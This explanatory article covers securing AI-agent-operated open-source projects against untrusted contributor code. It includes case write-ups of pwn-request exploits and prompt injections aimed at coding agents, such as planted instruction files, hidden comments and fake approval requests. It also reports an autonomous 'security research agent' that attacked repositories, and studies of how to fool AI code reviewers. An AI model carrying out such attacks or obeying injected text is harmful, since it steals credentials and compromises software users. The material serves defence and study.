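# Running untrusted code from contributors to AI-operated projects: sandboxes without network or credentials, and refusal when no sandbox is available

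## Why code from strangers endangers a project run by AI agents

Open-source software projects accept changes from people their maintainers have never met. To judge such a change, a project usually builds the altered program and runs its tests, which means executing a stranger's code on machines the project owns or rents. Maintainers have faced this risk for years. AI agents are programs built on language models that can read files, run commands and edit code. They have increased the risk because in some projects they now sort, review, test and repair much of what strangers send in. This raises the questions of how such a system can examine the code safely and what it should do when it has no safe place to run it.

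### How a stranger's change reaches a project

A project keeps its files and their history in a repository, often on the hosting site GitHub. A contributor is anyone, human or AI, who proposes code without write access to that repository. The contributor makes a personal copy of the repository, called a fork, edits the files there and sends a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the project's code. Someone with write access then merges or rejects it.

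Before that decision, the project normally checks whether the change breaks anything. Continuous integration (CI) is the automatic building and testing of proposed changes. GitHub's version, GitHub Actions, follows workflow files, which are lists of steps stored in the repository. The machine that runs a CI job is called a runner. Many jobs need a credential, which is any secret that grants access, such as a token, API key, password or signing key. For example, a job needs one to publish a release or post a comment in the project's name. GitHub also issues each job its own token, which may allow the job only to read the repository or also to change it.

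Untrusted code is any file a contributor controls, including tests, build scripts, configuration files and lists of dependencies (the outside packages a program needs). CI tends to execute these files before the program itself.

### A project run largely by agents

An AI-operated project is a software project in which AI agents do much of the triage, review, testing or repair, with or without a person approving merges. One example is AI SDK, the cloud company Vercel's toolkit for building applications on language models. It has over 20 million downloads a week, and by late June 2026 it had a backlog of more than 1,000 open issues (bug reports and requests) and almost 800 pull requests. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes the system Vercel built in response.

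One agent classifies each incoming issue or pull request, and another analyses it. For a feature request in July, the analysis agent wrote and ran a small program to confirm that the feature was missing, then drew up a specification. A separate agent implemented the feature and opened a pull request, and a review agent scored the result for side effects, performance and compatibility. A person read the evidence and merged the change, as happens with every change to the project. By Vercel's count, four weeks after launch, the factory's agents were writing 25 to 35% of the pull requests merged each week.

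Vercel's engineers added security measures when they built their second agent, which reproduces bugs, because it was the first to run code based on content the project did not control. Even if a bug report contains no code, it can lead an agent to write a program and run it.

Few projects have gone as far as Vercel, but parts of its arrangement are common. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, a study from May 2026, describes 1,033 ready-made AI components for GitHub workflows, whose uses include issue triage, pull request review, code changes and help with releases. One such component, which runs Anthropic's Claude Code agent, appears in more than 10,000 public workflows, according to Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper in *When an AI agent came knocking*.

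### What an attacker controls and wants

A malicious contributor can put a command in many places. GitHub Security Lab lists an existing build script, a new test that runs with the others, and the installation script of a newly added package, which runs before the build begins. Any of these can be part of a pull request that looks like ordinary maintenance. The contributor also chooses the names of branches and files, and a carelessly written workflow can execute part of a name as a command.

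AI agents can also be attacked through the prose they read. Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its instructions and its data in one stream of text and cannot reliably separate them. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that the website hides from human readers but that an agent receives in full. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items, not counting any injections written in plain view.

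The attacks were rare, but 24 of the 43 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's actual tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by reading the project's workflow first. Nineteen attacks were meant to steal secrets, 16 to make the agent do a side task, and eight to obtain a forged verdict. One of the side tasks required no technical trick. A user of a small chat-game bot requested a new command that would secretly award that user a million points, and asked the coding agent to hide this part during review. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and removing the hidden comments reduced that to zero.

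Attackers usually want credentials because these give them access to other targets. A token with write access lets a thief change the project's code. A publishing credential lets a thief release a malicious version under the project's name, which then runs on the machines of everyone who installs it. Some attackers want only computing time, and GitHub's rules for approving runs from forks exist partly to stop strangers from taking it. Grammel and Dodds also identify the theft of an agent's prompts as a risk.

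An AI agent with a command line chooses its steps as it works, whereas an ordinary CI job follows steps written in advance. Nobody can know beforehand which of a contributor's files the agent will run, so it is hard to protect an AI-operated project by vetting only its workflow files.

### How "make test" hands over the keys

GitHub can start a workflow on either of two events when a pull request arrives. The events have nearly identical names but very different consequences, as the worked example in GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* shows.

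On a pull_request event, GitHub takes the workflow file from the pull request's merge commit, which is the version of the project with the proposed changes included. If the pull request comes from a fork, an outsider may have written the steps that the runner executes. GitHub limits what this code can steal by giving the job a read-only token and no other secrets.

Under pull_request_target, the workflow file comes from the project's default branch, so an outsider cannot alter it. GitHub therefore gives the job the project's stored secrets and its own token, which can have write access. GitHub Security Lab explains that the event is meant for tasks such as labelling or commenting on pull requests, which need some permissions but don't involve the contributor's code. The event is safe if its default behaviour is left unchanged.

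The trouble starts when a maintainer wants both things at once. Perhaps the tests need packages from a private registry, and fetching those takes a secret. The maintainer chooses pull_request_target to get the secret, then changes one setting so that the workflow fetches the contributor's files in place of the project's. From there GitHub's example runs as follows:

1. A stranger opens a pull request from a fork in which the Makefile has changed. A Makefile is a file of build instructions.
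2. The project's workflow starts, with the project's credentials available to the job.
3. The checkout step copies the fork's files onto the runner.
4. The next step is the command "make test". The program make looks in the Makefile to find out what "test" means, finds the stranger's commands and executes them, with the project's token and secrets within reach.

The usual name for this is a pwn request: a pull request whose code a workflow runs with the project's own credentials.

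The checkout in step 3 puts the stranger's files on the disk but executes nothing. A workflow that stopped there and only compared the two versions or searched them for a phrase would be doing static reading, which means examining code as text or data without executing any of it. GitHub Security Lab regards that as safe even under pull_request_target. The danger begins at step 4, and only because the credentials from step 2 are still there.

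Step 4 can be hard to spot. A command that installs packages may run scripts that the contributor chose, and so may a tool that loads its settings from a file in the repository. Keeping secrets out of the workflow file does little to help, because the job's token is still in the runner's memory, where other programs on the machine may be able to read it. The pattern also occurs under other events, such as when a comment on a pull request triggers a workflow that fetches and tests it. GitHub (2026) changed its checkout component on 18 June to refuse the common forms of this pattern by default, and set 2 December as the date for enforcing a default policy that blocks pull_request_target in public repositories.

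### The hackerbot-claw campaign

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking projects whose workflows had this weakness or a similar one. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5". Sharma (2026) published a detailed account, *hackerbot-claw*, on 1 March, while the attacks were still going on. Sharma and later investigators name eight repositories between them.

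| Repository | Where the attacker put the instructions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy (Aqua Security) | A setup file that a check on pull requests used | Code ran; the attacker took over the repository |
| awesome-go | The source of a quality-check program | Code ran; a token with write access leaked |
| Akri | A version-numbering script | Code ran |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | A file name | Code ran; the attacker pushed a harmless commit to a side branch |
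| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | A branch name | Code probably ran |
| RustPython | A branch name | The command started, then failed on an encoding error |
| ambient-code's platform | The instruction file for an AI reviewer | The reviewer did not comply |
| Datadog's datadog-agent | The text of two issues, aimed at a triage agent | The agent did not comply |

Published totals differ. The most complete count is from Hamsen and colleagues at Datadog, who used the account's full activity log and found 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March. Sharma reported at least 12 pull requests against seven targets, and Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, counted 14. Graveline (2026), in *MegaGame10418*, listed the eight repositories in the table.

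Writers disagree on how many projects ran the attacker's code, mostly because they required different amounts of proof. Cohen confirmed three: Trivy, awesome-go and Akri. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* gives five out of seven, and Sharma's report gives four, five and six in different places. Datadog's investigators later confirmed that one of their workflows had executed the attacker's command, which makes four. Two more plausible cases would bring the total to six. The evidence for Microsoft's repository is largely that a step that should have taken milliseconds took over two and a half minutes, and RustPython's runner began to evaluate the planted command but did not complete it.

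The failures were ordinary. At Akri, any GitHub user could leave a comment that made the workflow run a script from the pull request. At awesome-go, the attacker made six attempts over 18 hours, and no one intervened before the fifth succeeded. Datadog's monitoring flagged the first pull request within seconds, and the company merged a fix about eleven hours later. The fix limited the workflow to members of the organisation, stopped it from pasting file names straight into commands, and cut the permissions of several workflows to read-only. Organisation-wide rules that Datadog had set earlier kept the attacker away from the main branch, and Hamsen and colleagues found that no secrets leaked.

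The two attacks on AI agents failed, but that is limited reassurance because a model's judgement sometimes fails. At ambient-code, the attacker had replaced a file of project instructions that Claude Code loads as trusted context, and the workflow gave the agent a token with write access. The agent flagged the planted text and ignored it. Sharma calls this the only defence that held in the campaign, though by the same account the workflow also restricted the agent to a handful of commands. Those commands could not alter files, but they could post comments, and the planted text asked for a fake comment approving the pull request. The project had only the model's judgement to prevent that comment. Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker allowed 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of getting an injection past Claude Opus 4.6, a model of early 2026.

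### What happened to Trivy

Many companies use Trivy to scan their software for known vulnerabilities. One of its checks on incoming pull requests ran under pull_request_target and executed files from the fork. The check had access to a token that apparently allowed changes across Aqua Security's open-source repositories. Proulx (2026), in *20 Days Later*, found at least 33 workflows that used this token. The check was meant to compare two versions of a program's interface, which hardly requires such broad access. The security firm Boost found the weakness with an automated scan on 29 November 2025, three months before anyone exploited it.

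Sharma attributes the theft to a pull request from hackerbot-claw on 28 February. Graveline found an earlier pull request against Trivy, which a throwaway account opened shortly after midnight UTC on 27 February and closed about a minute later. The token probably left the runner within ten minutes. Robert reproduces a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer compiled from audit logs. It fits Graveline's account better, because unauthorised use of the token began around noon on 27 February, about fifteen hours before hackerbot-claw's pull request. The maintainer believes one attacker controlled both accounts.

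On 1 March the attacker deleted Trivy's past releases, 178 of them by InfoQ's count, then renamed the repository and put an empty one in its place. Aqua Security removed the vulnerable workflow, restored the repository and replaced some, but not all, of its credentials. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attacker kept access through credentials that still worked. Proulx, writing on 20 March, found evidence that the company had replaced the stolen token, and left open how the attacker got back in.

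The second stage of the attack did far more damage outside the company. On 19 March the attacker published a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4, and redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on trivy-action, the component that other projects' workflows call to run a scan. More than 10,000 workflows refer to it. The planted code collected credentials from each runner that executed it, then let the real scan proceed so that the job looked normal. Aqua Security contained the attack in about three hours, but the attacker returned on 22 March, published two more malicious images and exposed some of the company's internal repositories.

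Others soon tried the same method. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* describes a separate campaign, active from 11 March, in which a single account opened over 475 malicious pull requests in 26 hours. UT Austin RSOC's *A free GitHub account was all it took* reports that in June Novee Security scanned about 30,000 prominent repositories and found more than 300 with workflow weaknesses that a stranger could exploit.

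### Four positions on what to do

If Trivy's check had run without access to credentials, the same pull request would have had no token to steal. Much of the debate is about how to achieve this, and the central tool is the sandbox, an execution environment whose limits are set from outside the code that runs in it, so the code cannot simply switch them off. Cutting the machine's network connection sets such a limit, but telling an agent in its prompt to stay off the network does not.

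The most cautious approach is for agents to read the contributor's files as text and never run anything in them. In GitHub's example, the workflow would end after the checkout, and the project would have to judge the change without a test result.

A project that wants the test result can run the code in a sandbox with no network connection and no credentials. If the Makefile is malicious, `make test` still runs it, but it can't steal credentials or send data out.

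Some tests cannot pass in a sandbox without network access or credentials, because they download packages or call an outside service. One position is therefore that code should run with limited access. The sandbox can connect only to a short list of approved destinations, and credentials either stay outside it or are few and narrow in scope. Vercel's factory works roughly this way. Each of its agents runs in a sandbox that contains only the secrets its task needs, and a separate layer restricts where the sandbox can connect.

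The remaining position concerns what a system does when the sandbox is missing or broken. The system fails closed if it refuses to run the stranger's code, and fails open if it runs the code without the protection. Many systems instead ask for a person's approval or print a warning. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory from the Open Source Security Foundation during the hackerbot-claw attacks, recommends requiring a maintainer's approval before any workflow runs for an outside contributor. Ambient-code's workflow only printed a warning when it skipped the check that should have kept strangers from starting its agent, and then it started the agent.

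## The case for reading the code without running it

A malicious build script does nothing until some program executes it, so a project that only reads the code blocks the attacker's main method of attack. That protection is one argument for making static reading the default. The others are that it has few drawbacks and that the project can still run the code later.

### What an attacker can do to a reader

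Running a stranger's code lets that stranger use the machine as a general-purpose computer. The code can search the disk and memory, start other programs and use the network, and whoever set up the machine must have foreseen every harmful use. If the project only reads the code, the attacker has to find a flaw in the software or AI model that examines the files, such as a bug in the parser or a weakness that lets a planted passage mislead the model. Such flaws exist, but the damage depends on what the software and model can do. If they have no credentials and can only return a verdict, an attacker who fools them can cause only a wrong verdict.

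Reading the code also needs no sandbox, so a project can still do it when the sandbox is unavailable. The project can repeat the reading on exactly the same bytes with another model or stricter instructions. Repeating a run is less informative, because a program can check the date or the machine and behave differently each time. Unlike reading, a run can also alter files or leave a process still running when the next job starts.

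Reading the code helps only if the review finishes before anything runs. In the hackerbot-claw attack on Datadog, according to the timeline Hamsen and colleagues published, the attacker opened the first pull request at 5:26:25 in the morning. Datadog's CI executed the planted command 17 seconds later, and the company's AI reviewer raised an alert 16 seconds after that. The command happened to fail, but the attacker opened a second pull request 18 minutes later, and its command worked 15 seconds after the pull request opened. The reviewer correctly flagged both pull requests but couldn't prevent either command from running, because CI did not wait for the review.

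### A safe procedure for reading

A system that reads contributions safely can work as follows.

1. Record the identifier of the pull request's latest commit and request everything by that identifier. Git computes it from the commit's contents, so a contributor cannot swap the files after the review without producing a new one.
2. Fetch the diff (the lines that the change adds and removes) and the full text of the affected files through the hosting site's API, as plain bytes, with a token that can only read.
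3. Skip the checkout and the installation. GitHub's checkout component normally writes the files into the directory where later commands run, and one of those commands may load a settings file that the contributor wrote.
4. Parse the files with tools that take their settings from the project and never from the contribution. A parser turns source text into a tree of its grammatical parts without evaluating any of it.
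5. Split a large change into pieces that the model can handle, and keep a list of everything it has not read.
6. Give the pieces to a model that has no secrets and very few tools. Hamsen and colleagues recommend permission to read one named file instead of permission to read any file.
7. Require an answer in a fixed form: the commit identifier, a verdict from a short list, the file and lines behind it, the reason, and the unread parts. An ordinary program then checks the form and discards anything else. The sample workflow that Hamsen and colleagues offer for labelling pull requests accepts three possible words and stops with an error on any other reply.

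In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) built a test environment close to this one. Their review agents see a pull request only through an API, with ten tools for tasks such as listing changed files, reading them and searching the code. One tool approves and merges the pull request, and a cautious project would leave it out.

Some analysis tools that appear only to read code also run parts of it. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that simplifies JavaScript files before an AI scanner examines them. Attackers often scramble the text in their code, and to unscramble it the program sometimes has to run a little of the file's own start-up code in a sandbox. A project without a sandbox would have to leave that text scrambled and list it as unread.

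### Datadog's reviewer

*Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, gives the fullest account of a system that reads code for malicious intent in daily use. Datadog receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week across its internal and public repositories, and a system called BewAIre examines all of them. In its first version, a language model received the diff with some facts about the author and the repository, and returned a verdict of benign or malicious with a written explanation. The system split large diffs into chunks and counted the whole pull request as malicious if the model judged any chunk malicious. Security engineers then investigated the flagged pull requests.

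Early prototypes raised false alarms on more than 10% of harmless changes. After six months of work, mostly on the prompts and test data, the rate fell to 0.03%. At Datadog's volume, that is a drop from roughly 1,000 false alarms a week to three.

The published figures are less informative about missed attacks. The reviewer's accuracy was above 99.3% on a set of several hundred pull requests, but harmless changes far outnumber attacks in that set, so a reviewer can score well by clearing nearly everything. Lamb and colleagues therefore also give the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless changes cleared. It was above 93.5%. A reviewer that cleared every harmless change could reach that figure while missing almost 13% of the attacks.

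In *From single pull requests to full software packages*, Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues describe a later version with two stages. A cheap model screens every change, and a stronger one investigates whatever the first flags. The second model can use GitHub's API to list commits, check whether the contributor added something suspicious and quietly reverted it, and look into their history. In the hackerbot-claw case, the first stage detected the command in the file name, and the second found that the account was seven days old and had no followers.

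On 690 test diffs, the second stage cut false alarms from 17 to zero and raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86%. That leaves one error, a missed attack. If the first stage let it through, the second stage had no chance to catch it, because the process ends once the first stage clears a change. Doutre and colleagues found that the first stage accepted web domains that imitated Datadog's own because it could not look them up. They fixed this with an ordinary program that compares every domain in a change with a list of likely imitations.

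When the team extended the system to whole software packages, it detected 95.5% of known malicious ones. Datadog measured all these results on its own collection of examples, which it also used to tune the system. It also sells the reviewer. The two alerts on hackerbot-claw are better evidence in one respect, because nobody at Datadog had chosen or seen those attacks beforehand.

### Reading compared with running

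Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, independently tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious packages and 7,288 popular harmless ones from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Packages differ from pull requests, but a reviewer of either has much the same question, which is whether the code attacks whoever runs it. The table shows four of the tools, one of them in two modes. The false-alarm figures for GuardDog and SocketAI are calculated from their published precision and recall.

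| Tool | How it judges a package | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | A language model reads the code beside similar known attacks | 93.8% | 108 |
| GuardDog | Fixed rules trace data through the code | 89.9% | about 180 |
| SocketAI | A language model reads the code and questions its own findings | 44.4% | about 50 |
| Packj, reading only | Flags any use of a sensitive function | 98.7% | 6,234 |
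| Packj, running the package | Also watches what the package does | 95.5% | 4,656 |

When it ran the packages, Packj caught slightly more attacks than IntelGuard, but it also flagged almost two thirds of the harmless ones. Running the packages didn't cause these false alarms, because Packj raised even more when it only read the code. The comparison shows that a good code-reading tool can come within two percentage points of the detection rate of one that has to run the malware, but not that reading is better than running in general.

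IntelGuard and SocketAI both used GPT-4.1 mini, so the 49-point gap between them comes from their procedures. A project that buys or builds a code-reading tool can therefore learn little about it from the model it uses. IntelGuard draws its examples from more than 8,000 reports on past attacks. SocketAI instructs the model to challenge its own findings, which led it to withdraw correct ones, and it examines at most 20 files per package.

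Most of the malware in this test was easy to recognise, since about 80% of the malicious packages did not conceal what they did. An attacker who knows that a project uses an AI reviewer would presumably try harder to hide malicious code.

Attackers can hide malicious code in a very large file. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues took 512 large files from npm packages and found that existing AI scanners analysed only 69 to 86% of them. In June 2026 attackers exploited this weakness in a package with over 100,000 weekly downloads, hiding their code in a 4.5-megabyte file, too big for many models to read at once. CASHEWS, which shrinks such files before the scan, raised the share analysed to at least 98.8% and cut the rate of missed attacks by up to 18.6 percentage points. A reader that skips a file and still reports the change as clean fails open, so the procedure needs a list of unread parts.

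Irrelevant code also lowers accuracy, even when it fits in the model's context window. In *MalTotal* (2026), models that received only the relevant snippets missed 2.0% of malicious JavaScript samples and none of the Python ones. False positives are common too. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) describes models that mistook ordinary network requests and file-writing commands for signs of malicious code.

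### Sabotage that looks like normal work

Code that steals a password has to find the password and send it somewhere, and a reviewer can notice both steps. But a contributor who only wants the project to merge a weakness they can exploit months later can leave far fewer signs.

Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *PRWeaver*, built 208 attacks of this second sort on ten open-source projects and tested them against six combinations of review tool and model. When the whole attack arrived in one pull request, the reviewers caught 42 to 79% of them. Splitting the attack across several pull requests did not help the attacker. Detection fell by 10 to 18 percentage points, compared with splitting alone, when each part was mixed with genuine code from the project's history under a description that plausibly covered both.

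The largest drop in detection came from having the reviewer read all the pull requests together. Three of the combinations caught 50 to 60% of attacks scattered among 24 harmless pull requests when they reviewed each one separately, but only 16 to 22% when they read everything at once. A project can avoid most of that loss by reviewing one pull request at a time.

In one of the attacks, two small edits to a "trust this browser" feature kept a stolen login cookie valid after the owner changed the password. The reviewer described both edits correctly but took them for deliberate trade-offs between security and convenience, and raised no objection.

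These results show that reading the code has serious limits, but they aren't a reason to run the tests instead. Wang and colleagues included an attack in the collection only if the project's relevant tests still passed, so those tests would have caught none of the attacks.

Melo and colleagues tested how much a contributor's explanation can sway the reviewer. They reversed real security fixes to restore the old flaws, then submitted the changes with 15 kinds of misleading description. Eight agents, each built on a different model, judged about 1,000 of these pull requests. The best three, based on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5, rejected roughly 70% or more under every kind of description. Some of the others rejected less than 40% under the most effective kinds.

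The most effective claims were ones the reviewer could not check, such as a statement that the team had already approved the change. GLM-5 did worst against that claim, yet it rejected more than 80% of the same code changes when they came with a different description. It could evidently detect the problem in the code but accepted the change because of the description. Melo and colleagues suggest that a reviewer should first list the contributor's claims, then test each one against the code. A simpler precaution would be to get a first verdict from the model on the diff before showing it any description.

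Both studies probably understate what a well-prepared reader can do. Melo and colleagues kept only pull requests that had fooled at least one of two small models, and they didn't mention security in their prompt. The models in both studies date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. But neither study measured false alarms, and an agent that rejected everything would have scored perfectly on SEVRA-Bench.

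### What the text of a program cannot reveal

Better models will miss less, but no reader can be perfect. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that if some programs behave a certain way when they run and others don't, no algorithm can correctly tell which is which for every program. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever sends out a password.

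A perfect detector of programs that send out passwords could be used to determine whether any given calculation ever ends. For any calculation that has nothing to do with passwords, someone could write a program that carries out the calculation and then sends a password. The program would send the password only if the calculation ended, so checking the program with the detector would show whether it does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every calculation, so no perfect detector can exist.

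The theorem rules out a reader that always gives an answer and is always right, but it allows one that sometimes answers "cannot tell". A project can reject code on that ground alone, since it has no duty to accept a change its reviewers can't follow, and it can ask the contributor to write the code more plainly. Running the code doesn't remove this limit either. A test run shows what a program did once, on one machine with one set of inputs, and a malicious program can wait for a different machine or different inputs.

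A more common obstacle is that a program's behaviour may depend on data that is not in the diff. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues give a harmless example, in which a few lines of JavaScript download a small file from a website, assemble a command from its contents and execute it. The command prints "Hello World!", but whoever controls the website could make the program do something else without changing its code. A reviewer who reads every line still can't tell what the program will do, but can see that it will execute whatever the website supplies, which is enough reason to object.

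Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), who work with 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems, demonstrated an attack on a coding agent in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*. Their repository held ordinary-looking code and setup notes. When a user asked Claude Code to get the project running, the agent met an error message with an instruction to run a setup command. The command started a script, which fetched a value from the internet and executed it. That value, which was never in the repository, gave the attackers control of the machine.

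Hall and Engelbrecht are right that no scanner would catch the harmful value itself, but their conclusion that no scanner would ever catch such an attack is too strong. The script openly executed something it had just downloaded, and a reader can flag that without knowing what the download contains. Legitimate installers do the same thing, so a rule that flags this would produce false alarms, but they should be tolerable if the project applies the rule only to lines that a pull request adds. The attack also depended on the agent running the setup command, so an agent that could only read the same files would not have been harmed.

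### Which decisions need a run

A project can safely act on a reading of the code alone when a mistake would only waste time. It can reject a pull request that contains an obvious attack, and a contributor who thinks the rejection is wrong can appeal to a maintainer. It can label a change, send it to the right person, or ask the contributor to remove a new dependency or explain a download. None of these steps runs the contributor's code.

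A clean verdict justifies much less. It is a good reason to test the code in a sandbox, but not to run it where it can reach the project's credentials or to let an agent merge it with no further check. Attackers can try again, as hackerbot-claw did at awesome-go, and even a reader that catches 95% of attacks will eventually miss one if they keep trying.

Some questions cannot be answered reliably without running the code. A model can read a change and predict that the tests will pass, and it will often be right, but a maintainer who needs to know has to run them. Claims that a change makes the program faster also need a run, because speed depends on the machine and the data as well as the code. So does reproducing a reported bug.

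Some changes contain nothing to run. A maintainer can merge a spelling correction in a user manual after reading it. The instruction files that AI agents load are also plain text, but a change to one deserves as much suspicion as a change to a build script.

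## How reading can end up running the code

The argument for reading a contributor's code before running it assumes that reading doesn't execute any of it, but many code review products can execute some. Some call analysis tools that load extensions from the project under review. Coding agents may apply settings stored next to the code, or run Git in the folder, where Git reads its own settings. Any of these extensions or settings can start a program that the contributor chose. A reviewer that avoids them all still relies on a language model, and the text the model reads can change what it does.

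### The CodeRabbit flaw

CodeRabbit is a commercial service that reviews pull requests with language models. According to its website in 2025, it had a million repositories under review. It also runs dozens of conventional analysis tools on the changed files, including RuboCop, which checks Ruby programs for errors and bad style.

RuboCop doesn't run the program it checks, but it can load and execute custom rules written in Ruby from a file named in its configuration. CodeRabbit searched the repository for a RuboCop configuration and passed whatever it found to RuboCop. Anyone who could get CodeRabbit to review a pull request could therefore choose code for its server to run.

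*How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how the security firm Kudelski Security confirmed this in January 2025 with a free trial account and a private test repository. The planted rule file sent back the server's environment variables, which are named values that an operating system passes to each program it starts. These included keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the address and password of a production database, and the private key that CodeRabbit's GitHub app used to identify itself.

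The app's private key was the most dangerous of these. Customers had installed the app more than 80,000 times, and each had allowed it to read and change code in public and private repositories. Anyone with the key could issue access tokens for any of those installations. Each token lasted ten minutes at most, but the holder could always issue another. Amiet puts the total at a million repositories, which is CodeRabbit's own count. That count probably includes some on other hosting sites, so the GitHub key may have given access to somewhat fewer. Amiet tried the key on a couple of installations, listed CodeRabbit's own private repositories, and went no further.

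CodeRabbit's AI reviewer posted a comment on the pull request warning of a critical security risk while the server behind it was running the attacker's code. The review service itself ran the code in this case, whereas CI ran the attacker's command at Datadog.

CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company normally ran such tools in a sandbox but had deployed RuboCop outside it by mistake. Kudelski reported the flaw on 24 January. CodeRabbit confirmed it and switched RuboCop off within an hour, replaced the exposed credentials within three hours, and moved RuboCop into the sandbox within 12 hours. An audit found no other service outside the sandbox, and the company added automatic checks to prevent another such deployment. CodeRabbit found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw. Both companies published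 their accounts on 19 August.

CodeRabbit could instead have tried to stop RuboCop from loading the contributor's rules. Amiet considers that hopeless as a general policy, because the service runs dozens of tools and an update to any of them may add a new way to execute code. A competitor's experience supports this view.

*How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) describes Qodo Merge, a review tool that let people change its settings through comments on a pull request. One such comment could make it send its GitHub token to an attacker. Qodo responded with a list of 16 forbidden settings. The library that handled the settings also evaluated expressions inside their values, so Amiet could change a forbidden setting without naming it. Qodo added another entry to the list, and Amiet got around that too.

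In the paid version, a configuration file in the repository exposed a key with full administrator rights over Qodo's Amazon cloud account. Qodo then removed the cause by switching off the evaluation of expressions. A few months later, Amiet found that the library could also load settings from Python files, which it executed, and he obtained the key again because Qodo had not replaced it. Qodo had fixed everything by October 2025. Its list of forbidden settings could have worked only if its engineers had known every feature of the library.

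### Settings that take effect before the user agrees

Coding agents read configuration from the project too, so that everyone on a team works with the same setup. In Claude Code, a settings file can define hooks, commands the agent runs automatically at certain moments, such as when a session starts. As a safeguard, the agent asks on startup whether the user trusts the folder.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three reports, received between mid-2025 and January 2026, of code that ran before the user had answered. In the most direct case, a developer copied a repository to review a pull request, and the repository's settings file defined a hook. Claude Code read the file as it started and ran the hook before displaying the question.

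Two groups of outside researchers published details of this and related flaws. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three they reported to Anthropic. Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* covers others found by the security firm Sonar. The MCP servers in the table are helper programs that connect an agent to outside tools.

| What the project's files could set | What happened | Repair |
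|---|---|---|
| Hooks | Commands ran once the user accepted a prompt that did not mention them | A clearer warning, August 2025 |
| Automatic approval of MCP servers | The helper programs started before the user could answer | Servers wait for the answer, September 2025 |
| Git's configuration, hooks, and a script that supplies the API key | Commands ran before the user could answer | All wait for the answer, December 2025 |
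| The internet address that Claude Code contacts | The user's API key went to that address before the user could answer | No requests until the answer, December 2025 |

The last flaw ran no code on the user's machine, but it still exposed a credential. Donenfeld and Vanunu report that someone who stole that key could read and alter files that the user's whole team had stored with Anthropic.

Anthropic's general fix, which took several rounds, was to delay reading a project's settings until the user has accepted the prompt. A version from November 2025 stopped running one Git command too early but still ran five others too early, and Nizry found that one of them could still start a program from the project. In April 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) recorded another way around the prompt, in which a repository could be made to look like a folder the user had already trusted.

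According to Adversa AI, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI all start the MCP servers that a project defines as soon as someone trusts the folder. The flaw, which Adversa AI describes in *TrustFall*, needs one keypress on a developer's machine and none on a CI runner. Even a perfect trust prompt would solve little for an AI-operated project, because nobody is at the keyboard to answer it.

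The person asked to trust a project also has little information on which to base the decision. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) tested what can happen between the user's consent and the first instruction. OpenAI's Codex agent asks for separate approval of each hook, but an MCP server from the project started without it. In Claude Code, a project setting changed where the computer looks for programs, and the agent then ran a substitute for Git that came with the project. Datadog's researchers advise treating the decision to trust a folder as a decision to run its setup script. Attackers already exploit that decision. In one campaign, fake recruiters persuaded developers to open and trust a project, and the code editor then ran a task from it.

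### Git settings in seven coding agents

Git keeps a repository's local settings in a hidden folder called .git. One setting, meant to speed up work on large projects, holds a command that Git runs to find out which files have changed. Any routine request for the repository's status triggers this command. Coding agents make such requests in the background to tell the model which branch it is on, and most users never see them.

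On 1 September 2026 the firm Manifold Security published eight flaws of this kind under the name GitSpawn. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) lists the seven agents affected: Claude Code (two flaws), Codex, Cursor, goose, Grok Build, Hermes Agent and Qwen Code. The flaws in Grok Build, Hermes Agent and Qwen Code, and the second one in Claude Code, still worked when Manifold retested them that day.

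OpenAI issued its own notices the same day. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) reproduces the one for this setting, which rates the flaw as high severity and lists version 0.131.0 of the Codex command-line tool as the fix. The command ran outside Codex's sandbox and without approval, with all the user's permissions. The sandbox and approval step were in place, but they covered only commands that the model requested, and here the agent's own software had called Git before the model was involved.

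A pull request cannot deliver this attack, because an ordinary clone (Git's way of copying a repository) does not include the sender's local settings. The whole folder has to arrive with its .git directory intact, as it does in a zip archive or on a shared drive. GitSpawn is therefore less dangerous to a project that takes all its contributions through GitHub. Such a project is still at risk if an agent unpacks an archive attached to a bug report, as an agent that reproduces bugs might naturally do.

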